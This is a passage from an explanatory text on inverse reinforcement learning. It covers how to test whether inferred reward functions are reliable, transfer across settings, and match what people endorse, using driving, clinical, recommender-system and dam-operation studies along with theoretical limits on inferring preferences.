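Noise also differs between datasets. If one town's records leave out the weather, more of its drivers' behaviour looks random, and all the fitted weights tend to shrink towards zero, though the ratios between them usually change less.

However, a ratio is unstable when the weight it divides by is uncertain. Suppose a driver's weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per euro, so an hour of her time is worth an estimated €15. If the weight per euro has a standard error of 0.32, its 95% interval runs from −1.43 to −0.17. Even if the analyst knew the weight on minutes exactly, the hour could be worth anything from about €8 to €70, so a second fit that gave €40 would not contradict the first.

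### A distance between whole rewards

Ratios don't help with a neural network's reward, or with cost maps that differ by shaping. For such cases, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The analyst first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma\,r(S,A,S')\big]$$

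Here *s′* is the next situation, and the capital letters are situations and actions drawn at random from distributions that the analyst chooses. The added terms cancel any shaping. He then calculates the correlation *ρ* between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation ignores scale, so the distance between the two drivers above is 0.

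The EPIC distance between the rewards for the trees and the bakery depends on the coverage distribution. In this example, *γ* is 1, the four places (home, the two junctions and the office) are equally likely to be drawn, and so are the two actions. If the coverage distribution contains the original trips, half on each road, the correlation is 0.82 and the distance is 0.30. If each road leads to each junction equally often, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. Even the first distance isn't zero, although both rewards predict the same behaviour on the original roads, because EPIC ignores only shaping that would leave the best policy unchanged wherever the roads led, and these two rewards predict different behaviour after a diversion.

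Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show this dependence. In a simulated maze, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from random movement, 0.00005 on steps from an expert, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached the spot more often. A policy trained on this reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. Recorded human behaviour usually resembles the expert's steps, so an analyst who uses it as the coverage distribution could miss a large error.

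*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that with broad coverage, EPIC relies on a learned reward's values for steps unlike any in its training data, where they are often inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) also proves that no distance of this type is "sound", meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap in reward between the best and worst policies. For example, two rewards could rank every real route in opposite orders and still have a distance near zero, because both include a huge penalty for a trip that can't happen. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss, but it grows with the size of the rewards, so the huge penalty raises it.

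An analyst should therefore report the distance for several coverage distributions, including one that represents the setting where he plans to use the reward.

### The same person on another day

Suppose many drivers each provide two months of trips, and the analyst fits each month separately. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in the fitted weights that comes from lasting differences between people:

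$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}+\sigma^2_{\text{session}}}$$

If the variance between people and the variance between one person's sessions are both 0.25, the weights from a single session have a reliability of 0.5. Averaging four sessions per person cuts the session variance to 0.0625 and raises the reliability to 0.8.

The session variance includes both estimation error and real change, and simulated recovery can help separate them. A standard error of 0.32 accounts for a variance of about 0.10, so the other 0.15 must come from something else, such as changing priorities or a habit that the model leaves out. The coefficient also depends on how much people differ, as does the correlation in a recovery test. If the variance between people were 0.05, the coefficient would fall to 0.17.

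Some versions of the coefficient measure consistency, which is high if people keep the same order. Others measure agreement, which also requires their values to stay the same. The difference matters when people get used to a task. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people's fitted sensitivities to reward and punishment almost tripled from the first day to three days later, then levelled off. A driver new to a town might show a similar shift as she learns the roads.

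Psychologists have retested people on many short reward-learning games. The parameter closest to a reward weight is usually reward sensitivity, which also reflects choice noise. Its reliability was 0.52 in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, where people chose repeatedly among four options. It was 0.34 in *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, which followed people over many runs of a game. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, 57 people repeated a task after at least ten days. Most measures had reliabilities between 0.40 and 0.77, but the reliability of punishment learning speed was −0.45, so people who learned quickly from punishment the first time tended to learn slowly from it the second time.

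Reliability estimates can depend as much on the analyst's choices as on the people studied. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which the reliability of learning rates ranged from −0.20 to 0.95, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data and fitted the model. Retest samples can also be unrepresentative, because people who come back and pay attention may be unusually consistent. In one of the paper's own tasks, 142 people completed the first session, but only 69 returned and met the criteria for inclusion.

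Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five tasks and retested 115 of them after two weeks. The average reliability was 0.43 when they compared separate estimates from each session, and 0.64 when they fitted both sessions in one model that also estimated the correlation between them. The joint model accounts for estimation error, so the higher figure describes how stable the underlying parameters are. The lower figure is more relevant to a company that personalises routes using one month of trips, because its estimates still contain that error. In one task, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero with both methods.

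### The same weight in another task

A parameter can be stable in one task and mean something different in another. Maria Eckstein and colleagues warned in 2022 that what such parameters mean depends on the task, and Pike and colleagues' results support this. People's learning rates in one task were unrelated to their learning rates in another. The strongest correlation between similar parameters was 0.23, or 0.35 in a joint model, for how consistently people chose the options they valued more. Grouping the parameters by task fitted the retest data better than grouping them by apparent meaning, though neither fitted well.

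Only the consistency of people's choices carried over between tasks, so a driver's inferred dislike of tolls may not predict what she will pay for fiction. Raw reward weights also depend on that consistency. A person's weights might therefore correlate across settings because she chooses carefully in both, even if her preferences in the two settings are unrelated. Comparing ratios of weights would help to rule this out.

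### Groups of people with different rewards

A separate reward for each person may be too noisy when each has provided little data, and one reward for everyone hides real differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve around a group average and uses that curve as the prior for each person, which moves each estimate towards the average:

$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{new}}=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat\theta_i-m)$$

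where *m* is the group average, *τ* is the standard deviation of people's true weights and *σ* is the standard error of person *i*'s estimate. If *τ* is 0.2 and *σ* is 0.32, each estimate keeps only 28% of its distance from the average.

Clustering instead assumes a few distinct groups, each with its own reward. The analyst guesses each group's reward and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The next step is to refit every group's reward, giving more influence to its likelier members. The analyst repeats both the calculation and the refitting until the groups stop changing. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that needs only recorded behaviour. It fits an imitation model to each person, then searches for reward weights under which no small change to that person's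 policy would earn more. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

Members of the same team later tried this on ten people who each drove 50 stretches of 40 seconds on a simulated three-lane motorway. The reward had three features: failing to move right when the lane was free, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front. With four groups, one group contained three drivers who kept right except to overtake, another contained five who cared mainly about keeping the road ahead clear so that they could go fast, and the other two were each in a group alone.

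The researchers checked the groups by scoring every driver under every group's reward. Drivers scored poorly under other groups' rewards, but this is weak evidence because the algorithm had put each driver in the group whose reward suited her best. The researchers also sorted the drivers by their average behaviour, without inferring rewards, and got different groups. They preferred the groups based on rewards, but nobody knows what the drivers wanted.

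The same team applied the method to Twitter, using posts from 14 accounts and the 5,745 accounts they followed. One of the three groups mostly reposted popular tweets, and its members turned out to be mainly commercial accounts. This is better evidence, because the fit didn't use account type. However, the researchers didn't know which tweets each user had seen, so they assumed a 1% chance that a user saw each available tweet. A different assumption could change what users appear to ignore.

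### Telling differences from noise

A clustering algorithm will find groups even if everyone has the same reward. Suppose 100 drivers all have the same toll weight, and an analyst estimates each one with a standard error of 0.32. If he splits the drivers at the median estimate, the average estimates of the two halves will differ by about 0.51. He could then describe one half as careful with money and the other as relaxed. If he kept the same halves but estimated the weights from the next month's trips alone, the averages would differ only by chance.

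The motorway study had 50 recordings per driver, so the researchers could have run a similar test by clustering the drivers on 25 recordings and checking whether clustering on the other 25 gave the same groups. They found that extra groups had nearly the same weights as the existing ones, which suggests that four groups were enough but doesn't show that all four were real. Simulating ten drivers with a single shared reward and clustering them would show how distinct the groups look by chance.

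To compare two towns, the analyst can pool the drivers, randomly reassign them to the towns (keeping each driver's trips together), refit both rewards and record the gap between them. After 1,000 repetitions, he knows what gaps to expect if the towns don't differ. With enough data, this test will detect even a trivial gap, so he should also use each town's reward to predict held-out trips in the other. If it predicts them almost as well as the other town's own reward does, a planner can probably ignore the difference for forecasts on those roads.

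### Comparing patient groups and hospitals

Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, ask whether clinicians treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, differently depending on the patient's sex, ethnicity or insurance. They plan to learn how clinicians treat one group, apply what they learned to another group, and measure how far that second group's actual treatment departs from it. They describe two datasets, one with 9,306 intensive care cases from a Boston hospital and one with 54,594 patients from a network of 12 hospitals.

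Despite their study's title, Jeong and colleagues don't compare any inferred rewards, and they leave the comparisons between groups to future work. Their main numerical results describe how well an imitation model predicts treatment, and their plots show that women tended to receive less of the drugs that raise blood pressure. The study therefore can't yet show whether clinicians pursue different aims for men and women, or whether the second dataset would reproduce the first one's result.

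Even a reliable difference between inferred rewards could have several explanations. If clinicians seemed to care less about raising blood pressure in women than in men, they might really have different aims for the two groups. Or the women might have been less ill in ways the records don't capture, or might respond differently to the drugs while the model assumes that everyone responds alike. An analyst could estimate treatment effects separately for each group and compare patients of the same clinician. Finding the same gap in a second hospital would make a fluke less likely, but both hospitals' records could omit the same symptoms.

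### When wrong rewards agree

Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned from different data or with different techniques, and argue that larger groups are more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result. This is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes. Often they share a cause of error:

- **Features.** Suppose the drivers in two towns like trees, the tree-lined roads all lead to bakeries, and the analyst's model has a feature for bakeries but none for trees. Every driver in both towns will appear to like bakeries.
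- **Priors.** Suppose the true toll weights in two towns are −0.4 and −1.2, each with a standard error of 0.32. If the analyst uses a prior centred on −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected gap between his estimates shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.07.
- **Habits.** A driver who takes road A because she took it yesterday may get nearly the same weights every month, so her reward will look stable even if she no longer has any reason to prefer that road.
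- **Constraints.** Clinicians in two hospitals may give the same treatment because both hospitals follow the same guideline, whatever the clinicians would prefer.

High reliability doesn't rule out any of these. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* draws the usual distinction between reliability, how precise a measurement is, and validity, whether it measures the right thing. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding more drivers doesn't help either if they all have the same reward, discount factor and roads.

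Agreement is more convincing when the datasets don't share the suspected cause of that agreement. A town where the tree-lined roads don't lead to bakeries would separate the first pair of explanations. The analyst can also refit with a much weaker prior and see whether the towns still agree. For the guideline, he could fit separate rewards to treatment decisions made before and after it was revised. A sudden shift in the reward at the revision would suggest that it had partly encoded the rules, though the revision might also have changed clinicians' minds.

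### When correct rewards disagree

Low reliability can reflect a real change in the person rather than a failure of the method. For example, a driver whose child has just started school may begin to care much more about arriving on time. Pike and colleagues note that high reliability would be undesirable for a parameter meant to track something changeable, such as mood. But random variation also lowers reliability, so changes in that parameter should follow changes in a separate measure of mood.

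The team behind the motorway study also looked for changing goals, using 65 years of records from the dam that controls Lake Como in northern Italy. The operator has to prevent floods around the lake, supply water to farms downstream and keep enough in reserve for droughts. With one reward for the whole period from 1946 to 2010, the weights were 0.47 on floods, 0.34 on supply and 0.19 on drought. The researchers then let the reward change four times, and had an algorithm choose the dates. These were the last three periods:

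| Period | Largest weights | Events that might explain them |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1988 | Supply 0.47, floods 0.33 | A long stretch of settled operation |
| 1989–2002 | Floods 0.94 | A record flood in 1987, followed by others |
| 2003–2010 | Drought 0.59, supply 0.41 | Severe droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006 |

An operator could plausibly become more cautious about floods after a record one. But the researchers chose five periods partly because these were the easiest to explain, so the match with history is weaker evidence than it looks. They also wonder why the flood period starts in 1989 instead of 1988. Floods get no weight in the last period, and it's hard to believe that the operator stopped caring about them. In dry years the lake may have been high too rarely for the records to show how much floods mattered. The researchers also warn that when features are badly designed, nearly all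 the weight tends to fall on one of them, which could explain the 0.94.

Records from after 2010 would be a fairer test. The researchers could predict the operator's releases twice, first with the 2003–2010 weights and then with the single set of weights for all 65 years. If the operator's goals had really changed and stayed changed, the 2003–2010 weights should predict better, especially in a wet year, when the two sets recommend different releases.

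## Asking people whether they endorse the resulting behaviour

Even if a driver's inferred reward stays the same from month to month, she may not want a car that acts on it. The most direct way to find out is to ask her. The analyst infers a reward from her driving, has a computer find the behaviour that scores highest under it, and lets her experience the result. If she approves after some thought, she endorses the behaviour. This is the only check that uses the demonstrator's own judgement, so it bears most directly on the claim that the reward captures what she values.

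### A blinded comparison

Suppose the analyst wants to test a reward for motorway driving. He records the driver in a simulator and fits weights on speed, lane changes and the gap to the car in front. A few weeks later she comes back and rides over the same stretch of road four times as a passenger, in random order. The four rides are:

- her own recorded drive
- the best drive under her inferred reward
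- the best drive under another driver's inferred reward
- a cautious default with low speeds and large gaps, the same for everyone

Neither she nor the person running the session knows which ride is which. She rates each one and then chooses between them in pairs. Each pair answers a different question:

| Comparison | What a preference for the first suggests |
|---|---|
| Her optimised drive or her recorded drive | The reward captures something she wants but doesn't always manage to do |
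| Her optimised drive or the other driver's | The reward captures something particular to her |
| Her optimised drive or the cautious default | Inferring her reward was worth the trouble |
| Her recorded drive or the cautious default | She is content to be driven as she drives |

The other driver's reward has to lead to noticeably different driving, or the second comparison will come out even however good the inference was. The rides also need to be equally smooth, because recorded drives contain small steering corrections that a computer wouldn't make, and she may prefer a ride just because it is smoother.

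Her optimised drive differs from her recorded one because the analyst has replaced her choices with a model of them and removed the randomness. To separate the effects of these two changes, he can add a fifth ride simulated from the fitted softmax policy, which should look like her usual driving. If she likes that ride but rejects the optimised one, the optimisation introduced the problem.

### Why optimisation exposes errors

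Say that in slow traffic the driver changes lanes at 55% of her opportunities. With *μ* = 1, the analyst infers that changing lanes is worth log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, more to her than staying put. A simulated driver with this reward and the same *μ* also changes lanes 55% of the time and seems realistic. But a car that always takes the option with the higher reward changes lanes at every opportunity. If constant weaving makes her feel sick, a reward that scores each lane change separately leaves this out, and her recorded trips contain too little weaving to reveal the omission.

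Searching through many options makes this worse. A fiction platform might estimate how much a reader would enjoy each of 1,000 stories. If the true values and the estimation errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the story with the highest estimate will typically seem about 4.6 points better than average, but half of that will be error. For a story picked at random, the average error is zero. The same errors can therefore do less harm if the platform imitates what readers usually choose instead of recommending the story with the highest estimate.

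People may endorse the behaviour that a wrong reward produces. Suppose a driver takes road A for the trees, but we infer a reward for passing the bakery. The optimised route is still road A, so she will approve of it.

### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

Engineers who personalise automated cars often assume that their customers already drive in the style they want from the car. In *STAGE*, for instance, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect users to want a car that drives much as they do.

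Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption on 15 students. Each student drove a simulated 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode through parts of it as passengers while the car drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

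In a pilot, some participants recognised their own drives from quirks such as braking too early with the simulator's stiff pedal. To prevent this, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, adjusted the controls and smoothed out the sideways wobble.

On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, though the difference was significant on only two of the four test tasks. On one of the others, they preferred a more aggressive style than their own on average. While watching their own driving, one participant complained that the car "gave a lot of room", more than they would have left.

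Participants' beliefs about their own driving style predicted their preferences much better than their actual driving did. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness of their preferred style correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. But between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style, and the defensiveness of their actual and perceived styles correlated at only 0.40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive. The influence could also run the other way, since people who enjoy a ride may assume it resembles their own driving because they think they drive well.

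The evidence that people prefer a driving style other than their own is weaker than the headline result suggests. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style on at least one task, but the other six never did. Someone choosing at random among four styles would pick their own on all four tasks less than 1% of the time. Ties for the top rating make that result more likely, but some people probably do like to be driven the way they drive. The significance test also seems to treat about 60 ratings as independent, although each person gave several.

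Later studies mostly agree with the average result. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) had 28 people drive in a simulator and then set the gap that adaptive cruise control should keep. The participants generally chose a larger gap than they had kept themselves, though the difference depended on their driving style.

Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people adjust how an automated car drove on a simulated motorway. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they did themselves, left larger gaps and stayed closer to the middle of the lane. Some of these differences may come from the software, because participants couldn't control lane position and a computer steers more steadily than a person.

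Shah and colleagues also report that people often preferred the inverse of their own driving. This may be an artefact of how the scores were calculated. If the researchers standardised the manual and automated drives together, they would get the same negative scores if everyone chose a car that drove more cautiously than they did, even if the fastest drivers still chose the fastest cars.

People can also find a cautious default too cautious. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) studied a system that controls a car's speed and never lets it exceed the speed limit. In one recording from a real road, the driver pressed the accelerator four times because the car was slowing too early for a lower limit.

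Schwager and colleagues built a version that learns from such interventions. Because people react late and then overreact, the software moves the start of each pedal correction up to three seconds earlier and averages the result with the original speeds. Of 43 drivers in a simulator, 40 rated the adapted speeds higher than the original ones, and the average rating rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5.

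Basu and colleagues replayed recordings, and in the other driving studies people adjusted the car or the car learned from their corrections. These studies give good reason to doubt that a passenger wants the drive that scores best under a reward inferred from her own driving. But none of them inferred a reward and optimised it, so they don't test such a drive directly.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

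Large platforms optimise for users' behaviour every day, so they offer a closer test of optimisation. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. This relies on an assumption similar to IRL's, that people's actions show what they want to see, though it isn't IRL itself.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 American Twitter users whether they endorsed what the platform's algorithm showed them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user. The researchers mixed these at random with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

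Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. A platform that judged its ranking by time spent would have missed users' lower ratings of the political tweets.

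Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers. The resulting top ten contained less anger and hostility. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. They had only those 20 or so tweets per user to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A larger pool might contain civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

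The effect of ranking by stated preferences also depends on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which such ranking reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They also cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, in which Andrew Guess and colleagues found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between parties. Those experiments measured lasting attitudes, so users could still have disliked what they were shown.

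In Milli and colleagues' survey, users judged tweets one by one, but a person can want to see one piece of celebrity gossip and be annoyed by ten. Any endorsement test that asks only about single items has the same limit, so the analyst should ask about whole feeds, or whole drives, as well as their parts.

### A model of users who can't stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform could harm users even if its only goal were to please them. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

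In their model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. While the reflective side is interested, each post is worth *v* to it on average, compared with *W* for whatever else she could be doing. After each post it stays interested with probability *q*. The impulsive side carries her on to the next post with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. If she visits the platform at all, the expected number of posts she sees is

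$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the expected net value to her reflective side is

$$E[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the posts she wanted to see. The second covers the ones she sees after she has had enough, each of which costs her *W*. The platform can measure *T* but not *S*. With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, the model gives:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Posts seen | Net value to the user |
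|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same average session length, although one change made the user better off and the other made her worse off. If a platform keeps making its content harder to stop, her sessions get longer until her net value reaches zero, and beyond that point she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement always peaks where her net value is zero if nothing else about the content changes.

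A user's repeated visits therefore show only that visiting is no worse for her than staying away. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and in some cases happier. But hard-to-stop content can also be good, since a gripping story may be a better one. In another version of their model, making content more gripping helps the user up to a certain point and harms her beyond it.

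Asking the user could reveal which side of that point she is on. The model treats the preferences of the reflective side as the real ones. This assumes something about what makes things valuable to a person, as well as about psychology.

### What a rejection can mean

Suppose the driver rejects the drive optimised for her inferred reward. The reward may be wrong, or the software may have failed to find the best drive under it. To check, the analyst can use the inferred reward to score both her recorded drive and the optimised one. If the recorded drive scores higher, the software missed a better drive. If the optimised drive scores higher and she still prefers her own, her judgement contradicts the reward, at least as a guide to how she wants to be driven.

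A driver may also disapprove of her own habits. If she follows too closely when she is late, she could dislike a car that does the same. In that case she should also dislike a recording of her own drive, provided she doesn't recognise it. The inferred reward could then accurately describe her driving, faults included, and the analyst would need a model of those faults to infer what she would rather do.

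Or she may apply different standards to machines. Basu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control, which could also be true in a taxi. The analyst can show the same drive to two groups, telling one that a person is driving and the other that a computer is. If only the second group objects, people are stricter with machines. If both groups object, they probably want something different as passengers from what they want as drivers, and a reward inferred from their driving doesn't establish what they want as passengers.

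People sometimes reject a system whose behaviour they like. In Schwager and colleagues' study, six drivers rated the adaptive system lower overall than the original, although only three preferred the original speeds. Several explained that the car hadn't shown them what it was doing, since it might display a set speed of 70 km/h but drive at another speed it had learned from them. Others had pressed a pedal by accident and found it irritating to undo what the car had learned. An analyst who asked only about overall satisfaction could have mistaken either complaint for a rejection of the speeds people chose on purpose.

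### What an approval can mean

Approval is just as ambiguous, because people may only be being polite, particularly to a researcher who has obviously built the system. Schwager and colleagues recruited their participants internally, and coworkers may be kinder than customers. The drive optimised for another person's reward helps reveal this, because someone who is only being polite should approve of that drive too.

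People can also approve of behaviour because of how it was described to them. Schwager and colleagues told participants that the systems adjusted to their preferences in some way, so people might have expected to feel understood. To measure this effect, an analyst can randomly label some of the drives "personalised for you", including drives personalised for somebody else. If the ratings follow the label, they are weak evidence about the reward.

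The effect of familiarity is harder to remove. The adaptive system needed data from the original one, so everyone tried the original first and had driven the 4.5-kilometre route five times before trying the adaptive system. They might have rated any second system higher because they had got used to the road and the simulator. A control group that used the original system in both halves would show how much ratings rise with practice.

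People's behaviour can help to check what they report. Participants intervened during 55% of their driving time with the original system and 23% with the adaptive one, and politeness alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. But part of the drop comes from how the researchers counted interventions. Drivers had to re-enter their preferred speed on every trip with the original system, whereas the adaptive one stored it and the researchers counted only new changes.

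The most serious problem is that people may not see all the consequences of the behaviour they approve. A passenger notices that a fast drive saves four minutes, but not that it raises the fuel bill or frightens a cyclist. Someone may like every recommended episode but be shocked by the monthly total. A clinician reviewing a simulated treatment can judge whether it looks sensible, but not whether the patient would have recovered.

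The analyst can disclose such consequences and ask again. If the reader withdraws her approval when she learns about them, her first answer depended on not knowing. He can also repeat the question after a month of use, when the novelty has worn off and some of the consequences have appeared. However, no list of consequences will be complete, and the way he presents them also frames the question.

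### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

When a person rejects a drive because the reward is wrong, the analyst must find out which part of the reward is wrong. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a method for a robot to look for the gap in its reward and ask about it. In their example, someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and sometimes moves it close to a laptop and sometimes keeps it farther away. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

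Their model of the demonstrations shows why:

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big\{\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\phi_i(\tau)\Big\}$$

Here *φ*ᵢ(*τ*) is the total of feature *i* over a movement *τ*, *θ*ᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and *β*ᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of *β*ᵢ and *θ*ᵢ affects behaviour, so the demonstrations look the same whichever of the two is zero.

The method compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the demonstrator attends to it or ignores it. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When fitting the reward, the method gives the new demonstrations more influence over the named feature and the original ones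 more influence over the rest.

Merker and colleagues tested the request on 12 people who guided a real robot arm. After people heard which feature was uncertain, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when people received no guidance, and by 0.016 when they only watched the robot's current attempt.

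Most of this benefit seems to have come from the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature still matters because it gives the analyst reason to believe that people attended to it. People who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem. But the explanation didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it, the same number as preferred watching.

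In this study the robot always named the right feature, and the researchers could score the learned reward against a known answer because they had told participants which four goals to pursue. Outside such a study, a driver who leaves cyclists anything from half a metre to three metres of space may really be indifferent to the distance. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking people whether an uncertain feature matters and collecting new demonstrations only if it does.

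Some people can't demonstrate what they want. A nervous driver may want a smoother merge than she can manage, and Basu and colleagues suggest that learning from demonstrations needs other kinds of input for this reason. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, ask the passenger to compare driving styles, and after each answer they adjust the car's cost function. They use recorded human driving only to choose which styles to try first. In simulation, this found a suitable style faster and exposed the passenger to fewer bad ones.

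Once the analyst has used the driver's answers to adjust the reward, her approval of the same drives is no longer an independent test of the reward. He should leave some roads and traffic conditions out of his questions, optimise the revised reward on those, and repeat the blinded comparison.

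## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

When a driver rejects a recommendation based on her inferred reward, the analyst may have mistaken one of her errors for a preference. Suppose her true weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per euro. At the junction where the motorway saves 11 minutes and costs €2, she would take it on 65% of mornings if she knew the travel times. If she thinks it saves only five minutes, the local road seems better by 0.6, and she takes the motorway on 35% of mornings.

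An analyst who knows her toll weight, and assumes that she knows the travel times, writes *w* for the value of each minute saved and solves

$$11w-1.6=-0.6$$

He infers a weight of 0.091 instead of 0.2, and reports that she values her time at about €6.80 an hour instead of €15. If she underestimates all time savings in the same proportion, his wrong weight perfectly predicts her choices between any two routes, whatever the tolls. Her trips depend on both what she wants and how she chooses, so they constrain only the combination of the two.

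### Any reward fits some way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's way of choosing as a planner *p*, which turns a reward *R* into a policy. A planner and a reward together explain someone's behaviour if *p*(*R*) equals the policy that person follows. They assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy and the environment, so the analyst would learn nothing more by observing the person.

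Even then, every reward fits. For any reward, the analyst can pair it with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward is. If a driver takes the motorway every morning, all of these pairs explain it:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the motorway, 0 for the local road | She wants to take the motorway |
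| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the motorway, 0 for the local road | She hates the motorway and always does what she hates |
| Take the motorway whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and drives by reflex |

The construction in the second row works on any pair. If a rational driver with reward *R* explains the trips, so does a driver with reward −*R* who always does what is worst for her. Under a fixed choice model, diverting a road can help show whether a driver likes the trees or the bakery, but no diversion can distinguish these two drivers because they would respond to it in exactly the same way.

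This matters when a machine will act on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue as follows:

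1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore becomes a program for the policy once we add a short instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any pair in the table once we add a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to the action the policy takes". These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
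3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only another short instruction. A sensible account of what someone wants is therefore about as simple as an account in which they want the opposite.

They also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the pairs in the table. It would have to specify every human bias numerically, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which cultures and individuals disagree about. They don't prove this conjecture, since "sensible" has no formal definition. But the main argument holds without it, because even if the sensible account were as simple as those pairs, simplicity would give no reason to choose it over them.

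The argument is weaker on the choice of programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the basic steps above to be short, as they are in ordinary languages, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

### Adding assumptions and other evidence

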